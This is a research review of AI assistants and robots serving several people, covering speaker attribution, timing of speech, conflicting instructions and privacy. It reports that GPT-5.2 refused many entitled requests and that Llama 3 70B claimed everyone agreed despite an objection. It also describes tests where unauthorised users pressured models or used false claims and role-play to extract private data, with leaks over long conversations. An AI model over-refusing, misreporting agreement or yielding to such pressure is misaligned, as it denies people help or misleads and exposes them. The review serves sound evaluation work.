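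In the restaurant booking, the system merged several speakers into one. Shih and colleagues showed how much information this can destroy by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro transcripts of group conversations with and without labels such as "Speaker 1". It answered 87.5% of questions about the conversations correctly with the labels and 4.8% without them. The researchers chose material that a model could work out only with the labels, so the loss would be smaller in everyday talk. But the result with labels shows that the model could follow a group when the transcript identified the speakers.

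A system can also attribute one person's words to another, even long after the conversation. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) examined this in a memory store built from ten conversations, some of which had speakers with the same name. When a question concerned one of these speakers, 54.3% of the prompts assembled for the model contained a fact from another speaker's conversation. Restricting the search to the person the system was talking to lowered this to 30.1%. These figures measure how often wrong facts reached the prompt, and a model might still ignore some of them.

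Finally, the system may treat whoever spoke last as the only user. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes assistants that mistook a nearby or similar-sounding speaker for their main user and let that person alter a request in progress. In Hana's family, Katsu might say "six is better" after the robot has booked for seven, and the robot would change the booking without asking Mari, letting the order in which people spoke settle any disagreement. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) argues that an assistant serving a group must give a single response that reconciles what different members have said, even when they disagree.

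### Wake words and commercial voice models

Commercial assistants avoid some of these failures by waiting until somebody addresses them. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes this as normal for products from smart speakers to the voice modes of chatbots. A wake word such as "Hey Alexa" keeps the assistant out of conversations it hasn't been invited to join. It helps much less once an exchange has begun, because the assistant then generally treats each utterance as a turn that needs a response. If Hana wakes the robot to make the booking, it may take Katsu's next remark to Mari as a new instruction.

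Shih and colleagues tested commercial voice models in two situations. In the first, somebody addressed the assistant by name and invited it to speak. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime responded every time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Live responded 99% of the time. The second was a game for two teams, each with a leader and a follower. When a leader said a word, the follower on the opposing team had to answer and everybody else had to stay silent. The assistant was one of the followers, so it had to recognise which leader had spoken. GPT-Realtime correctly chose whether to speak 48.4% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Live 52.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

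The results suggest that the models struggled mainly with working out from the sound who had spoken, rather than with the rules of the game. GPT-Realtime was right 76% of the time when it played against one person alone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 98.4% of the time when it was given labelled transcripts of the group game. A single word such as "Penguin" gives a model little sound from which to recognise a voice. Both commercial models stayed close to chance even when a line in the prompt said that several people might be talking.

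### Making silence an output

A language model has to output something each time it runs, but its designers can reserve one output to mean silence. When the model produces that output, the surrounding software plays no sound. The model can then process every remark without answering all of them.

Nama and colleagues built a dataset to teach models when to use such a mark. They took 16,000 questions and answers from Yahoo Answers and had GPT-4-turbo write a group conversation about each one, with two to six people and an AI assistant. The scripts contain the silence mark wherever the assistant has nothing useful to add. This produced 216,799 examples, each pairing up to eight recent messages with what the assistant did next. The assistant speaks in about 14% of them, usually without anyone having called on it by name.

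The researchers trained some models only to decide whether to speak or stay silent, and others to write the reply as well. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The last two columns apply its error rates to 100 turns, 14 of which call for the assistant to speak.

| Version of the model | False intervention rate | Missed intervention rate | Unwanted remarks in 100 turns | Missed remarks in 100 turns |
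|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 73.1% | 12.8% | 63 | 2 |
| Trained to choose | 4.4% | 52.1% | 4 | 7 |
| Trained to choose and write the reply | 0.7% | 76.8% | 1 | 11 |
| Trained to choose, then reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 18.6% | 20 | 3 |

Training on the examples changed the model from speaking far too often to speaking too rarely. The four models that also learned to write replies missed between 74% and 79% of the turns where they should have spoken, while those that only decided whether to speak missed about half.

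Imbalanced data probably explains much of this. Silence is correct in 86% of the examples, so a model can score well by rarely speaking, and the two smallest models learned never to speak. Having to write the reply makes the imbalance worse, because replies vary while silence is always the same mark.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries out responses and receives a score for each. This step reduced the missed interventions but brought back many of the false ones. The model probably became readier to speak because Nama and colleagues filled half of each training batch with turns that called for speech. Without this balance, it quickly stopped speaking altogether. The extra penalty they gave false interventions cannot explain the change. The final version would make about 11 useful remarks and 20 unwanted ones in 100 turns.

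A remark counts as "unwelcome" here if GPT-4-turbo had scripted silence at that point. Real people in the same conversation might have welcomed it, or wanted it later.

### When people want to hear something

In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked the participants themselves when an AI should contribute to a group chat. Groups of two to four people discussed a research question or planned a trip or event by text. Afterwards, 384 factual messages were written that could have helped, such as the price of a hotel. Each member then marked the best moment for each message and the range of acceptable moments, or rejected the message.

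The researchers gave these finished messages to 15 language models, so the models only had to decide when to send them. In the live test, a model saw the conversation one turn at a time and answered yes or no after each turn, and its first yes was final. The table gives averages over all the models and their settings. The outsiders were people who took the live test but had not been in the conversations.

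| Who chose the moment | Matched someone's best moment | Fell within someone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models that could see five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models that could see the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Outsiders, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

When live models mistimed a message, they usually sent it too early. They sent 46.4% of their messages before any participant would have accepted them, and only 1.0% after it was too late for everyone. The outsiders were also too early 39.7% of the time, so part of the difficulty is that nobody can know where a conversation will go. The best model did better than the outsiders, matching a participant's best moment 32.8% of the time.

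Early answers are likely because the model must decide at every turn of the test whether to speak. If it wrongly says yes on just 2.5% of turns, and the first acceptable moment is 25 turns away, it has a 47% chance of speaking too soon (1 − 0.975²⁵). An agent that listens continuously has the same problem, because it also decides at every turn and a single error makes it interrupt.

Another cause is that the models consider whether a message is relevant, but rarely whether it should wait. When they decided to speak, 92.8% of the justifications in their written reasoning were that the message fitted the current topic. They weighed waiting in only 0.14%. If Katsu mentions dinner while the family is still choosing a film, a restaurant's prices are relevant, but the family may not want them for another ten minutes.

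Participants all chose the same best moment for only 30% of the messages, but 77% of the messages had at least one moment that everyone found acceptable. An agent therefore has a reasonable chance of finding a time that suits the whole group if it can learn to wait.

### Weighing reasons to stay silent

In *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025), Liu, Wu and colleagues designed a method that makes a model consider reasons against speaking. They first asked 24 people why they had spoken or held back in text chats. Relevance was the most common reason, but people also mentioned whether a remark filled a gap in the group's knowledge, was urgent, or repeated a point somebody else had made. Some held back to give quieter members a chance.

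The Inner Thoughts method turns these considerations into a score. It has five stages:

1. A new message, or ten seconds without one, starts the process.
2. The system retrieves stored memories that resemble the latest message.
3. The model writes several short candidate remarks, called thoughts, which nobody else sees.
4. For each thought, the model gives reasons for and against saying it, then rates how strongly it should speak, from 1 to 5.
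5. The system compares the ratings with a threshold and either voices the best thought or stays silent.

The rating takes account of the model's uncertainty and of how long the agent has been silent:

score = (Σ *p*(*s*) × *s*) × 1.02ᵏ

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability the model assigns to rating *s*, and *k* is the number of steps since the agent last spoke. Suppose Katsu says the Italian restaurant is always full, and the robot's candidate remark is that the restaurant has free tables on the terrace. If the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to a rating of 3, 0.6 to a rating of 4 and 0.1 to a rating of 5, the sum is 3.8. With a threshold of 4.0, the robot stays silent if it has just spoken. Three steps after it last spoke, the score reaches 4.03 and the robot makes the remark.

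That threshold applies when anyone may take the turn. If the current speaker has chosen somebody else to speak next, the score must pass a higher threshold before the agent interrupts. In *Beyond What to Say*, Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to Werewolf, a game of hidden roles in which both speech and silence can arouse suspicion. They set the two thresholds at 4.0 and 4.3.

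With those thresholds, the bonus for silence in the original formula could make the robot interrupt Mari's answer with the remark about the terrace. After seven steps the remark would score 4.37, high enough to interrupt her, although it had become no more urgent. Designers could avoid this by applying the bonus only when the turn is open.

Liu and colleagues found that, more than 82% of the time, people preferred their method to a system that predicted the next speaker and then wrote a reply. Wang and colleagues object that the judges had not taken part in the conversations they reviewed. The judges' preference shows that the method seemed more natural than the alternative, but seeming more natural is easier than speaking when participants would want the system to.

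### Following what the group has settled

Language models can also miss their chance to speak. In *Speak for Me*, Khan, Kirstein and colleagues (2026) tested models as delegates that attend a meeting for an absent person. They replayed 137 recorded meetings from the AMI corpus and checked whether the delegate made each of the person's original points at about the right time. GPT-4o stayed silent in 51.4% of these cases when given a long stretch of transcript and a briefing on the person's views.

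In one meeting, the group asks whether a remote control will have lights beneath its buttons. The absent designer's delegate has a briefing that includes a point about where to put the lights, but nobody has addressed the designer by name, and the delegate says nothing. Khan and colleagues attribute such failures to poor tracking of what is happening in the meeting.

The researchers' own system, CAPA, keeps a written record of the current topic, decisions, open questions, people's positions, points already covered and whose turn it is to speak. It updates the record after every turn and consults it before deciding whether to speak. In the same meeting, CAPA suggests putting the lights around or inside the buttons, which the real designer also went on to suggest.

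With this system, the delegates stayed silent in only 2.5% of cases and made the right point in 52.2%, up from 26.1%. In the remaining 45.3% they spoke but earned no credit, often because they made a different point than the person had. When the researchers replaced the record and its corrections with more transcript in a smaller set of meetings, the share of points recovered fell by 22.4 percentage points. A robot could keep a similar record for Hana's family, with "time of dinner" as an open question, six as Katsu's suggestion and seven as Mari's. On hearing "Book it", the robot would then check the time with Katsu.

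The 2.5% does not show that CAPA stays quiet when it should. Khan and colleagues built every test case around a moment when the absent person had something to say, which favours a delegate that speaks readily. The participants were also recorded, so they could not object when the delegate spoke at a bad time.

These delegates and the models in Wang and colleagues' live test failed in opposite ways. One difference is that the models in the live test had a finished message and needed only a reason to send it, while a delegate had to recognise an opportunity and choose a point to make. Designers should therefore test a model on the job it will do, rather than assume it is generally too talkative or too quiet.

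### Speaking aloud

Most of this work uses text, where a mistimed remark does limited harm. Oh and colleagues explain that people can skim a chat message, leave it for later or ignore it. A spoken remark takes up everyone's time and takes the turn of whoever might have spoken next. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a 25-word correction lasts ten seconds. Mari could keep typing while the correction appeared in a chat, but at the booth she has to wait or talk over the robot, and Katsu may have changed the subject by the time it finishes.

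Jarvis, an agent built by Oh and colleagues, joins meetings and speaks aloud. The group gives it a document beforehand, and it avoids much of the difficulty of timing by speaking only when people need a fact from the document or get one wrong. After each turn, Jarvis uses one call to a language model to look for such a problem and another to check whether the participants have fixed it. Under a fixed rule, it speaks only if the problem has come up twice and nobody has resolved it, which gives the group a chance to correct itself first.

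Jarvis then waits for two seconds of silence. If somebody talks for half a second while it is speaking, it stops. What it does next depends on how much it has said:

- Less than two seconds: it starts again at the next opening.
- Two to five seconds: it resumes from the beginning of the interrupted sentence.
- More than five seconds: it drops the rest.

In a test of the stopping rule, Jarvis stopped speaking in 51 of 54 interruptions. A speech model that has to decide for itself whether to stop may be less reliable. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, MiniCPM-o stopped properly in only 56% of the cases where a person settled a question while the model was still answering.

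Oh and colleagues tested whether Jarvis spoke at the right times in artificial discussions of 180 research papers. It responded to 91% of the unanswered questions and 77% of the uncorrected errors, and it stayed silent 97% of the time when the participants had dealt with the problem themselves. Without the waiting rule and the check for corrections, it stayed silent only 16% of the time when people corrected their own mistakes.

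The researchers then ran 14 online meetings with 23 participants, in which one person deliberately made false statements about a paper. Jarvis decided on 164 interventions, of which 163 were correct or partly correct. It acted on 52 of the 84 planted errors, and the participants corrected another ten first. When Jarvis failed, it usually did so by saying nothing. It tracked each participant's voice separately, which is harder for a robot whose visitors share a microphone.

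In some parts of the meetings, Jarvis raised a virtual hand and spoke only after someone gave it permission. Ten participants preferred this, five preferred it to speak directly, and eight said it depended on the situation. They rated the raised hand as less intrusive, but it always came after the direct version, so they had already had time to get used to the agent. Jarvis typically waited 6.5 seconds for permission, but one in ten waits lasted more than 50 seconds, and nine requests expired because nobody responded within a minute.

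A robot with an arm could raise a real hand, which takes no speaking time and is easy to ignore, like the quizmaster's raised eyebrows. It could also use Jarvis's rule if Katsu says the restaurant opens on Mondays but its listing shows otherwise. The rule would not help the robot decide whether to suggest a different restaurant, because no document can show that the family has chosen the wrong one.

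## Whose requests to follow and whose information to reveal

Suppose Katsu and Mari also have a robot at home. At half past eight, Mari tells it to turn off the television, and their nine-year-old daughter, Yui, tells it to leave the television on until the film ends. The robot has heard them both correctly and identified who said what, but it can't follow both requests, and it can't serve them one after the other as it could with Aiko and Yukio. Later, Yui asks what Mari has bought her for her birthday, and the robot has that information because it placed the order.

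A robot with several users needs to know who has authority over what, and what it may tell each user about other people. A robot with only one user would rarely face either problem, because nobody else would be giving it instructions and most of what it knew about people would have come from that user.

### One agent with several principals

In economics, a principal is a person on whose behalf an agent acts. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* treats a shared assistant as an agent with several principals, each with their own aims, level of authority and private information. The agent should choose the action *a* with the highest value of

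Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*)

Here *U*ᵢ(*a*) is how good the action is for person *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight the agent gives that person. A policy also rules out some actions completely. The agent may not follow one person's request over a conflicting one from someone with more authority, and it may not reveal private information to anyone without permission to see it.

Suppose the robot is choosing a time for the family's dinner and knows how much each person would like each option, on a scale from 0 to 10:

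| | Six o'clock | Seven o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| Katsu | 10 | 4 |
| Mari | 2 | 9 |
| Hana | 5 | 6 |
| Total with equal weights | 17 | 19 |
| Total if Katsu counts double | 27 | 23 |

The robot books seven o'clock if everyone's preferences have equal weight, and six if Katsu's count double. If Hana has to eat before half past six because of her medicine, the policy could rule out seven regardless of the totals. Whoever sets the weights and the policy therefore makes the hardest decisions. The robot would also have to find out how strongly each person feels, and anyone who learned that it adds up preferences would have a reason to exaggerate.

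### Which instructions the models followed

The researchers fixed the policy in advance and tested whether 26 language models could follow it. They set the tests in a company with invented employees. In the first task, a chief executive might tell the model to halt development of a new product and draft an announcement, while an engineer asks it to continue the work and post updates on a personal blog. The model had to list the instructions it accepted, giving priority to people with more authority, and then carry them out.

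The score for choosing which instructions to follow combines precision (the share of accepted instructions that the model should have accepted) with recall (the share of instructions it should have accepted that it did accept). Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9%. The older GPT-5.1 scored 94.5%, but GPT-5.2 scored only 57.1% and accepted fewer than half of the instructions it should have. Designers therefore can't assume that a newer model will be better at choosing instructions.

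Most models also carried out instructions less accurately when people's requests conflicted. As a control, the researchers gave four of them only the requests from the people with the most authority, one person at a time.

| Accuracy in carrying out instructions | Requests agree | Requests conflict | Conflicting requests removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9% | 73.6% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
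| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3% | 49.7% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0% | 60.2% | 71.2% |

The paper concludes that conflict between users substantially impairs performance, but the control, which removed the competing requests, supports this for only two of the four models. Qwen3-30B regained its accuracy, and GPT-4o-mini regained about a third of what it had lost. GPT-5.2's accuracy did not change, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell further. For those two models, the instructions in the conflict scenarios may simply have been harder to carry out.

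Claude Sonnet 4.5 also seemed to rely partly on job titles. When the researchers gave the most junior employees the highest authority and told the models that authority depended on who owned the task, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 63.6%. The other three models were unaffected. A robot with a similar bias might listen to Katsu rather than Yui about Yui's birthday party, even after her parents had put her in charge of it.

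Writing down who has authority didn't reliably improve accuracy. A register of people's roles, with a procedure for settling conflicts, raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8, and made no clear difference for the other two models.

### Leaks over a long conversation

In the second task, the model guarded information such as a salary database. It had to answer an HR director's question about total salaries but tell an engineer nothing about possible pay cuts. In some versions, people without permission falsely claimed to have it, pressured the model or tried to draw the model into role-play. The privacy score measures how well the model kept information from people without permission, and the utility score measures how well it served people with permission.

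| | Privacy, first reply | Privacy, last reply | Utility, last reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.6% | 77.8% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.4% | 92.6% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.1% | 96.7% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.9% | 99.0% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 61.2% |

By the end, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had leaked something in 36% of the conversations. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 did better, but its privacy score fell from 99.7% to 91.1% over ten rounds. A test with a single question would miss most of these leaks, which matters because a child who wants to know about her birthday present will ask more than once.

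GPT-5.2 never leaked private information, but it often refused people who were entitled to an answer. Protecting privacy doesn't require so many refusals, since GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, scored 98.1% for privacy and 92.9% for utility.

When the researchers reran the conversations with each person alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected information better than in a group, but the other three models protected it worse. GPT-5.2 leaked in 32% of the conversations where it was alone with someone who lacked permission, and in none of the group conversations. It also fulfilled 99.5% of legitimate requests when alone with the person asking, compared with about 60% in a group. Designers therefore need to test a home robot both with the whole family and with each member alone.

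### Telling one person about another

The company tests included a rule about which information to protect. Al-Ratrout and colleagues tested models without such a rule in LOOKAWAY, their set of artificial conversations between two characters and an agent. Each character had a profile of eight facts, only four of which came up in the conversation. In 120 turns, one character asked the agent about the other, for example what she liked to do in her free time.

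The researchers varied which profiles the agent had, then used another language model to check which facts appeared in its answers.

| Model and profiles | Gave a fact about the right person | Described the asker instead | Used an unrevealed fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3.6, none | 12.6% | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| qwen3.6, asker's only | 14.5% | 29.8% | 3.3% |
| qwen3.6, both | 56.2% | 6.5% | 45.3% |
| mistral-small3.2, none | 11.5% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
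| mistral-small3.2, asker's only | 14.0% | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| mistral-small3.2, both | 39.1% | 8.6% | 25.9% |

When given only the asker's profile, both models often answered a question about someone else by describing the asker. Giving them both profiles mostly fixed this, but also led them to reveal facts the other person had not mentioned. When Xenia asked how Astrid liked to spend her time, qwen3.6 told her that Astrid worked long hours on a farm and watched television shows, neither of which Astrid had mentioned.

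For qwen3.6, all of the net improvement came from answers that included an unrevealed fact. About 11% of answers described the right person without including such a fact, whether the model had one profile or both. The models rarely mixed up the two people, so they were disclosing facts they had matched to the right person.

The 45.3% is partly due to the questions. Of the 120, 80 were about something the other person had not revealed, so a specific, correct answer had to disclose it. The facts were also mostly harmless, and nobody had told the models to keep them private.

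The researchers then gave qwen3.6 both profiles and one of two privacy instructions. The milder instruction was to use only what a person had said aloud. The stricter one described each profile as confidential to its owner and required the model to say it didn't know when asked about anything unsaid.

| Instruction | Disclosed a fact when asked about something unrevealed | Answered when asked about something already revealed |
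|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Milder | 24.4% | 61.5% |
| Stricter | 8.8% | 20.5% |

The milder instruction halved disclosure and had no statistically significant effect on legitimate answers. The stricter one prevented most disclosures but also made the model refuse to repeat things that both characters had already heard. If Mari had just told Yui that she liked jazz, a robot with this instruction might refuse to remind Yui of it a minute later.

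Keeping a profile out of the prompt is more reliable than telling the model not to use it. When qwen3.6 had only the asker's profile, it stated an unrevealed fact in 3.3% of its answers, no more often than when it had no profiles and could only guess. Software could likewise give the model only the facts that the people present may hear. The model would also need an instruction to admit when it doesn't know, or it may describe the asker instead.

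### When everyone can hear the answer

To apply such a restriction, the software needs a rule about who may hear what. The rule must depend on the listener, because the birthday present is a secret from Yui but not from Katsu, so labelling each fact as private or public is too crude. A better basis is contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 account of privacy, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. For example, a doctor may pass a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on whom the information is about, who passes it to whom, and what those people can reasonably expect.

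The protocol for the company tests gives each person a private session with the assistant and a separate reply. When a robot speaks aloud, everyone within earshot can hear it, including side participants, bystanders and overhearers it hasn't noticed. The robot therefore has to consider whether all of them are allowed to know the answer, not only the person asking.

Suppose Mari asks, "When's my hospital appointment?" while Yui is playing behind the sofa. Mari is entitled to every detail, and by asking aloud she has already let Yui know there is an appointment. The robot can answer "Tuesday at ten", but adding "in the cancer clinic" would tell Yui something Mari may not want her to hear. The robot should leave out details Mari didn't ask for, and if the answer itself is sensitive, send it to her phone.

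Refusing to answer can also reveal a secret. If Katsu asks whether Mari is busy on Tuesday and the robot replies, "I can't tell you that," he will guess that she is. To avoid this, the robot would have to say "You'd better ask Mari" whenever he asks about her diary, even if she is free that day.

The robot also needs to remember who was present when someone revealed a fact. In LOOKAWAY, both characters heard the whole conversation, so each knew what the other had said. But at home, Mari might tell Hana about a job offer while Katsu is out. A transcript would include what Mari said, but not that Katsu wasn't there to hear it. Al-Ratrout and colleagues suggest testing agents that keep a record of what each person has said. In a household, that record should also include who was present.

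All this depends on the robot recognising voices and noticing who is nearby, and it will make mistakes at both. When it isn't sure who is asking or who can hear, it should show sensitive answers on a private screen.

### What developers' rules settle

AI companies publish rules for how their models should treat instructions from different sources. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority: OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product, then the user's. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one.

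That makes sense when one person has changed their mind. But Mari and Yui are both users, so if the robot applied the rule to them, Yui could keep the television on by speaking last. The ranking doesn't include a household policy to prevent this, but the robot's developer could set one at the developer level, where it would outrank anything Mari or Yui said.

A separate rule requires a robot acting for someone to keep to the limits they agreed on, such as a maximum cost, unless "the original user or developer" approves a change. If Mari has told the robot to spend up to 5,000 yen on groceries, Yui can't add a video game to the order without Mari's approval.

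In one of the document's examples, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. OpenAI counts a flat "no" as a mistake, partly because the user could be a parent listening with a child. These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, but none of the listed changes concerns conflicts between users.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes principals from third parties. Claude should give weight to the instructions of principals, who include the businesses that build products with it and the people who use those products. It should also give weight to the interests of third parties, but it doesn't act on their behalf. A robot's developer would have to decide whether Yui is a user or a third party. If she is a user, the robot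 has two principals who disagree. If she is a third party, the robot should take into account that she misses the end of the film, but it needn't obey her.

Claude should also respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". This supports letting Hana choose her own meal, but it doesn't determine when the family should eat, because that affects all of them.

The constitution is more definite about secrets. Claude should basically never lie to anyone it interacts with, though it may decline to share information. When Yui asks about her present, a robot that follows this rule can say "You'll have to wait and see," but not "Nobody has bought you anything."

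### Four ways to settle a conflict

The simplest rule is to obey the owner. It is predictable, quick and suited to decisions about the robot itself, such as resetting it or spending money from the owner's account. But buying a robot doesn't give Katsu authority over his mother-in-law's dinner or his wife's diary, and this rule would let him use the robot to watch both women.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* uses a fixed ranking of employees in its test but warns against treating that ranking as a recommendation. In real use, authority should come from an explicit policy that people can inspect, based on things like ownership, delegation and consent. People should also be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

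Another rule is to follow whoever the decision affects. This works well when it affects mainly one person, as with Hana's meal, but is less helpful when it affects everyone. It can also give the wrong answer for children, as with Yui's bedtime, which affects her most but is her parents' responsibility.

The robot can also ask the group: "Katsu would like six and Mari would like seven. Which shall I book?" This leaves the decision to the people it affects and shows them a disagreement they may not have noticed. Asking takes time, though, and Hana may go along with whoever speaks first. The robot also has to avoid revealing anyone's private reasons when it describes the choice.

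Current models are not very good at collecting everyone's answers. In the third company task, the assistant had to find a meeting time that suited everyone. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80.1% of the time, and most models did worse when people shared their availability only when asked. One older model, Llama 3 70B, announced that everyone agreed although a participant had explicitly objected. When the researchers kept the same calendars but let one organiser speak for everyone, four models' success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. A robot could make its job easier by asking the family to choose one person to confirm the booking, after repeating the plan aloud so that the others can object.

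Finally, the robot can wait until people agree instead of choosing between them. This avoids taking sides only if waiting favours nobody. If the robot does nothing about the television, Yui gets what she wants. Waiting can also hurt everyone, since the restaurant may fill up before the robot books the family a table. Waiting is most useful before an action that is hard to undo, such as deleting the family's photographs.

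None of these rules suits every request, so the household should agree in advance who decides what. Parents could decide about bedtime, and each adult about their own diary and meals. For shared plans with no agreed decision-maker, the robot should ask, and wait before acting if a misunderstanding would have serious consequences. Under that arrangement, the robot should follow Mari's instruction about the television. It can still tell her first that the film has six minutes left, in case she didn't know, and then do as she decides.

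## Trials of language-model robots with several people

A robot at a booth or in a living room has to work out who spoke, decide whether to answer, turn to the right person, and reply, all before the conversation moves on. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, often on recordings or transcripts. In a trial of a complete robot, an error in one part can disrupt the others, but the people talking to the robot can also help it.

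### A robot for groups and a robot for one

*Evaluating multi-party interactions with social robots* (Hernández García, Gunson and colleagues, Interaction Studies, April 2026) is the most direct test of the drawbacks of assuming a single user. The researchers connected a language model to a robot's perception and movement software so that it could manage a conversation with several people. They compared this system with a baseline that could handle only one person. Twenty-seven pairs of people had four conversations with each system, some to complete a task and others with no set purpose, for a total of 108 conversations per system.

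People slightly preferred the system built for groups, and interaction with it was more balanced overall. Hernández García and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

The preference is smaller than the tests of language models would suggest. In the test by Shih and colleagues, a model lost nearly all its accuracy without speaker labels. If a live robot lost that much accuracy, people should have strongly disliked the baseline. Perhaps they didn't because two cooperative people can adapt to a single-user robot. Katsu and Mari could agree on seven o'clock between themselves and let Mari do the talking, so the robot would have only one user, as its designers assumed. That would also make the conversation less balanced, which fits the other finding. The single-user assumption may therefore reduce people's chances of taking part more than it lowers their opinion of the robot.

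Each pair met both systems, so neither system could do better just because it happened to get more talkative or easily pleased pairs. But the trial compared whole systems, so it can't show which ability made the difference. The museum study by Müller and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the agent's wording.

Trials often compare a robot with a baseline that lacks several of its abilities. *ARIS* (2026) describes another such trial, in which pairs of people met two versions of a robot. The full version recognised people it had met before, kept a model of how they were related, performed physical tasks, and could decide when to start or withhold a reply. The baseline used a language model but could do none of this. If people preferred the full version, they might have been responding to its movements rather than to how it handled two speakers.

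### An earlier robot in a hospital

Seven of the eight researchers on the 27-pair trial had already put a language-model robot in a hospital memory clinic. *Multi-party Multimodal Conversations Between Patients, Their Companions, and a Social Robot* (Addlesee, Cherakara and colleagues, 2024) describes the robot, a humanoid called ARI. Patients often spend a whole day at the clinic with a friend or relative, much of it waiting, and ARI was there to give them information and some light distraction.

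*A Multi-party Conversational Social Robot Using LLMs* (2024) describes a robot that decided when to take a turn, answered questions from information in its prompt, and could tell jokes or run a quiz. If a patient paused in the middle of a sentence, such as "Where do I find the...", the robot could ask what they were looking for. This is useful for people who have trouble remembering words, but the question is harder to time when a companion is present, because the companion may be about to supply the missing word.

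Companions also make it harder for the robot to track what each person wants. The group recorded 29 conversations between patients, companions and the robot, and found that people shared goals, answered each other's questions and stated goals on someone else's behalf. If a man says "My wife needs to know when her appointment is", a system that attaches each request to its speaker will look up his appointments instead of hers. The robot has to record both who made the request and whom it concerns.

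### Two conversations and one discussion

The hospital robot had no speaker recognition, as Abbo, Pinto-Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-party open-ended conversation with a social robot*, point out. They added it to a Furhat robot. Their system works like this:

1. A set of microphones estimates the direction of a voice.
2. The system matches that direction to a face in the camera picture. It compares the face and the voice with samples that each person gave beforehand, and trusts the face if the two disagree.
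3. A speech recogniser transcribes the words, and the system adds them to a record of the conversation under the speaker's name.
4. The robot takes the turn if the last speaker is looking at it, or after a long silence.
5. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, receives the record and a list of the people present. It chooses whom to address and writes the reply.

If somebody starts talking while the robot is speaking, the robot pauses, and it carries on from the same place if they stop. Only the words it spoke go into the record, so the model doesn't respond as if people had heard the rest.

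Thirty young adults took part, in pairs who knew each other. In one scenario, the two people held separate conversations with the robot on different topics, alternating every few turns. In the other, both people and the robot had one discussion together. Every pair did both scenarios, in varying order. The conversations lasted 12.4 minutes on average. The researchers then checked the robot's decisions against video.

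| | Separate conversations | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Robot addressed the right person | 92.6% | 79.3% |
| Robot addressed the wrong person | 7.0% | 13.6% |
| No addressee recognised | 0.4% | 7.2% |
| Face identified the speaker correctly | 94.7% | 80.0% |
| Face identified the wrong speaker | 4.2% | 19.5% |
| Voice identified the speaker correctly | 26.8% | 18.4% |
| Voice identified the wrong speaker | 0.4% | 4.5% |
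| Voice identified nobody | 72.8% | 77.0% |

The first three rows count the robot's own utterances and measure whether it answered the right person. The addressee benchmarks test a different skill, working out whom people were addressing.

The robot did worse in the shared discussion partly because the model usually addressed whoever had spoken last. In the separate conversations this was nearly always correct, since each person was talking to the robot. A simple program that always answered the last speaker might have scored about as well there. In the discussion, the last speaker had often been talking to their friend, or both people had spoken at once.

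Mistakes about who had spoken probably explain much of the remaining gap, because a robot that answers the last speaker will address the wrong person if it misidentifies that speaker. Identification by face fell from 94.7% to 80.0%, almost the same drop as in choosing the right person to address. The similarity is only suggestive, because the published figures don't show whether the two errors happened together. The same two faces were in view in both scenarios, so the extra errors more likely came from linking a voice to the wrong face than from confusing the two faces.

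The voice recogniser was little help. It failed to name anyone for 72.8% of utterances even in the separate conversations, where people mostly spoke one at a time. Overlapping speech therefore can't be the main reason for the failures, though Abbo and colleagues attribute them to it, along with short remarks and quick changes of speaker. When the recogniser did name someone, it was right about 80% of the time in the discussion and 98% in the separate conversations. A robot can occasionally use a recogniser like this to confirm what the camera indicates, but can't depend on it.

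### What the errors were like

In one exchange from the trial, the robot addresses someone plausibly but still gets the conversation wrong. A has taken up cycling, and the robot asks whether A rides alone or with a group. B talks over the end of this question to ask, "Have you tried mountain biking?" The robot replies that mountain biking adds a new challenge, then asks A by name which trails A usually rides.

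Abbo and colleagues count this as a failure to acknowledge B. B may also have been asking A, in which case the robot should have said nothing and let A answer. Instead, the robot treated B's words as a new topic for its own conversation with A, who now had three questions to deal with.

The model was better at bringing in a second person when nobody interrupted. After A said that fast roller coasters were the best, the robot responded to A and then asked B, by name, whether B liked them too. People enjoyed being included this way when the robot also turned to look at them, but they were unsure whom it was addressing if its head didn't move.

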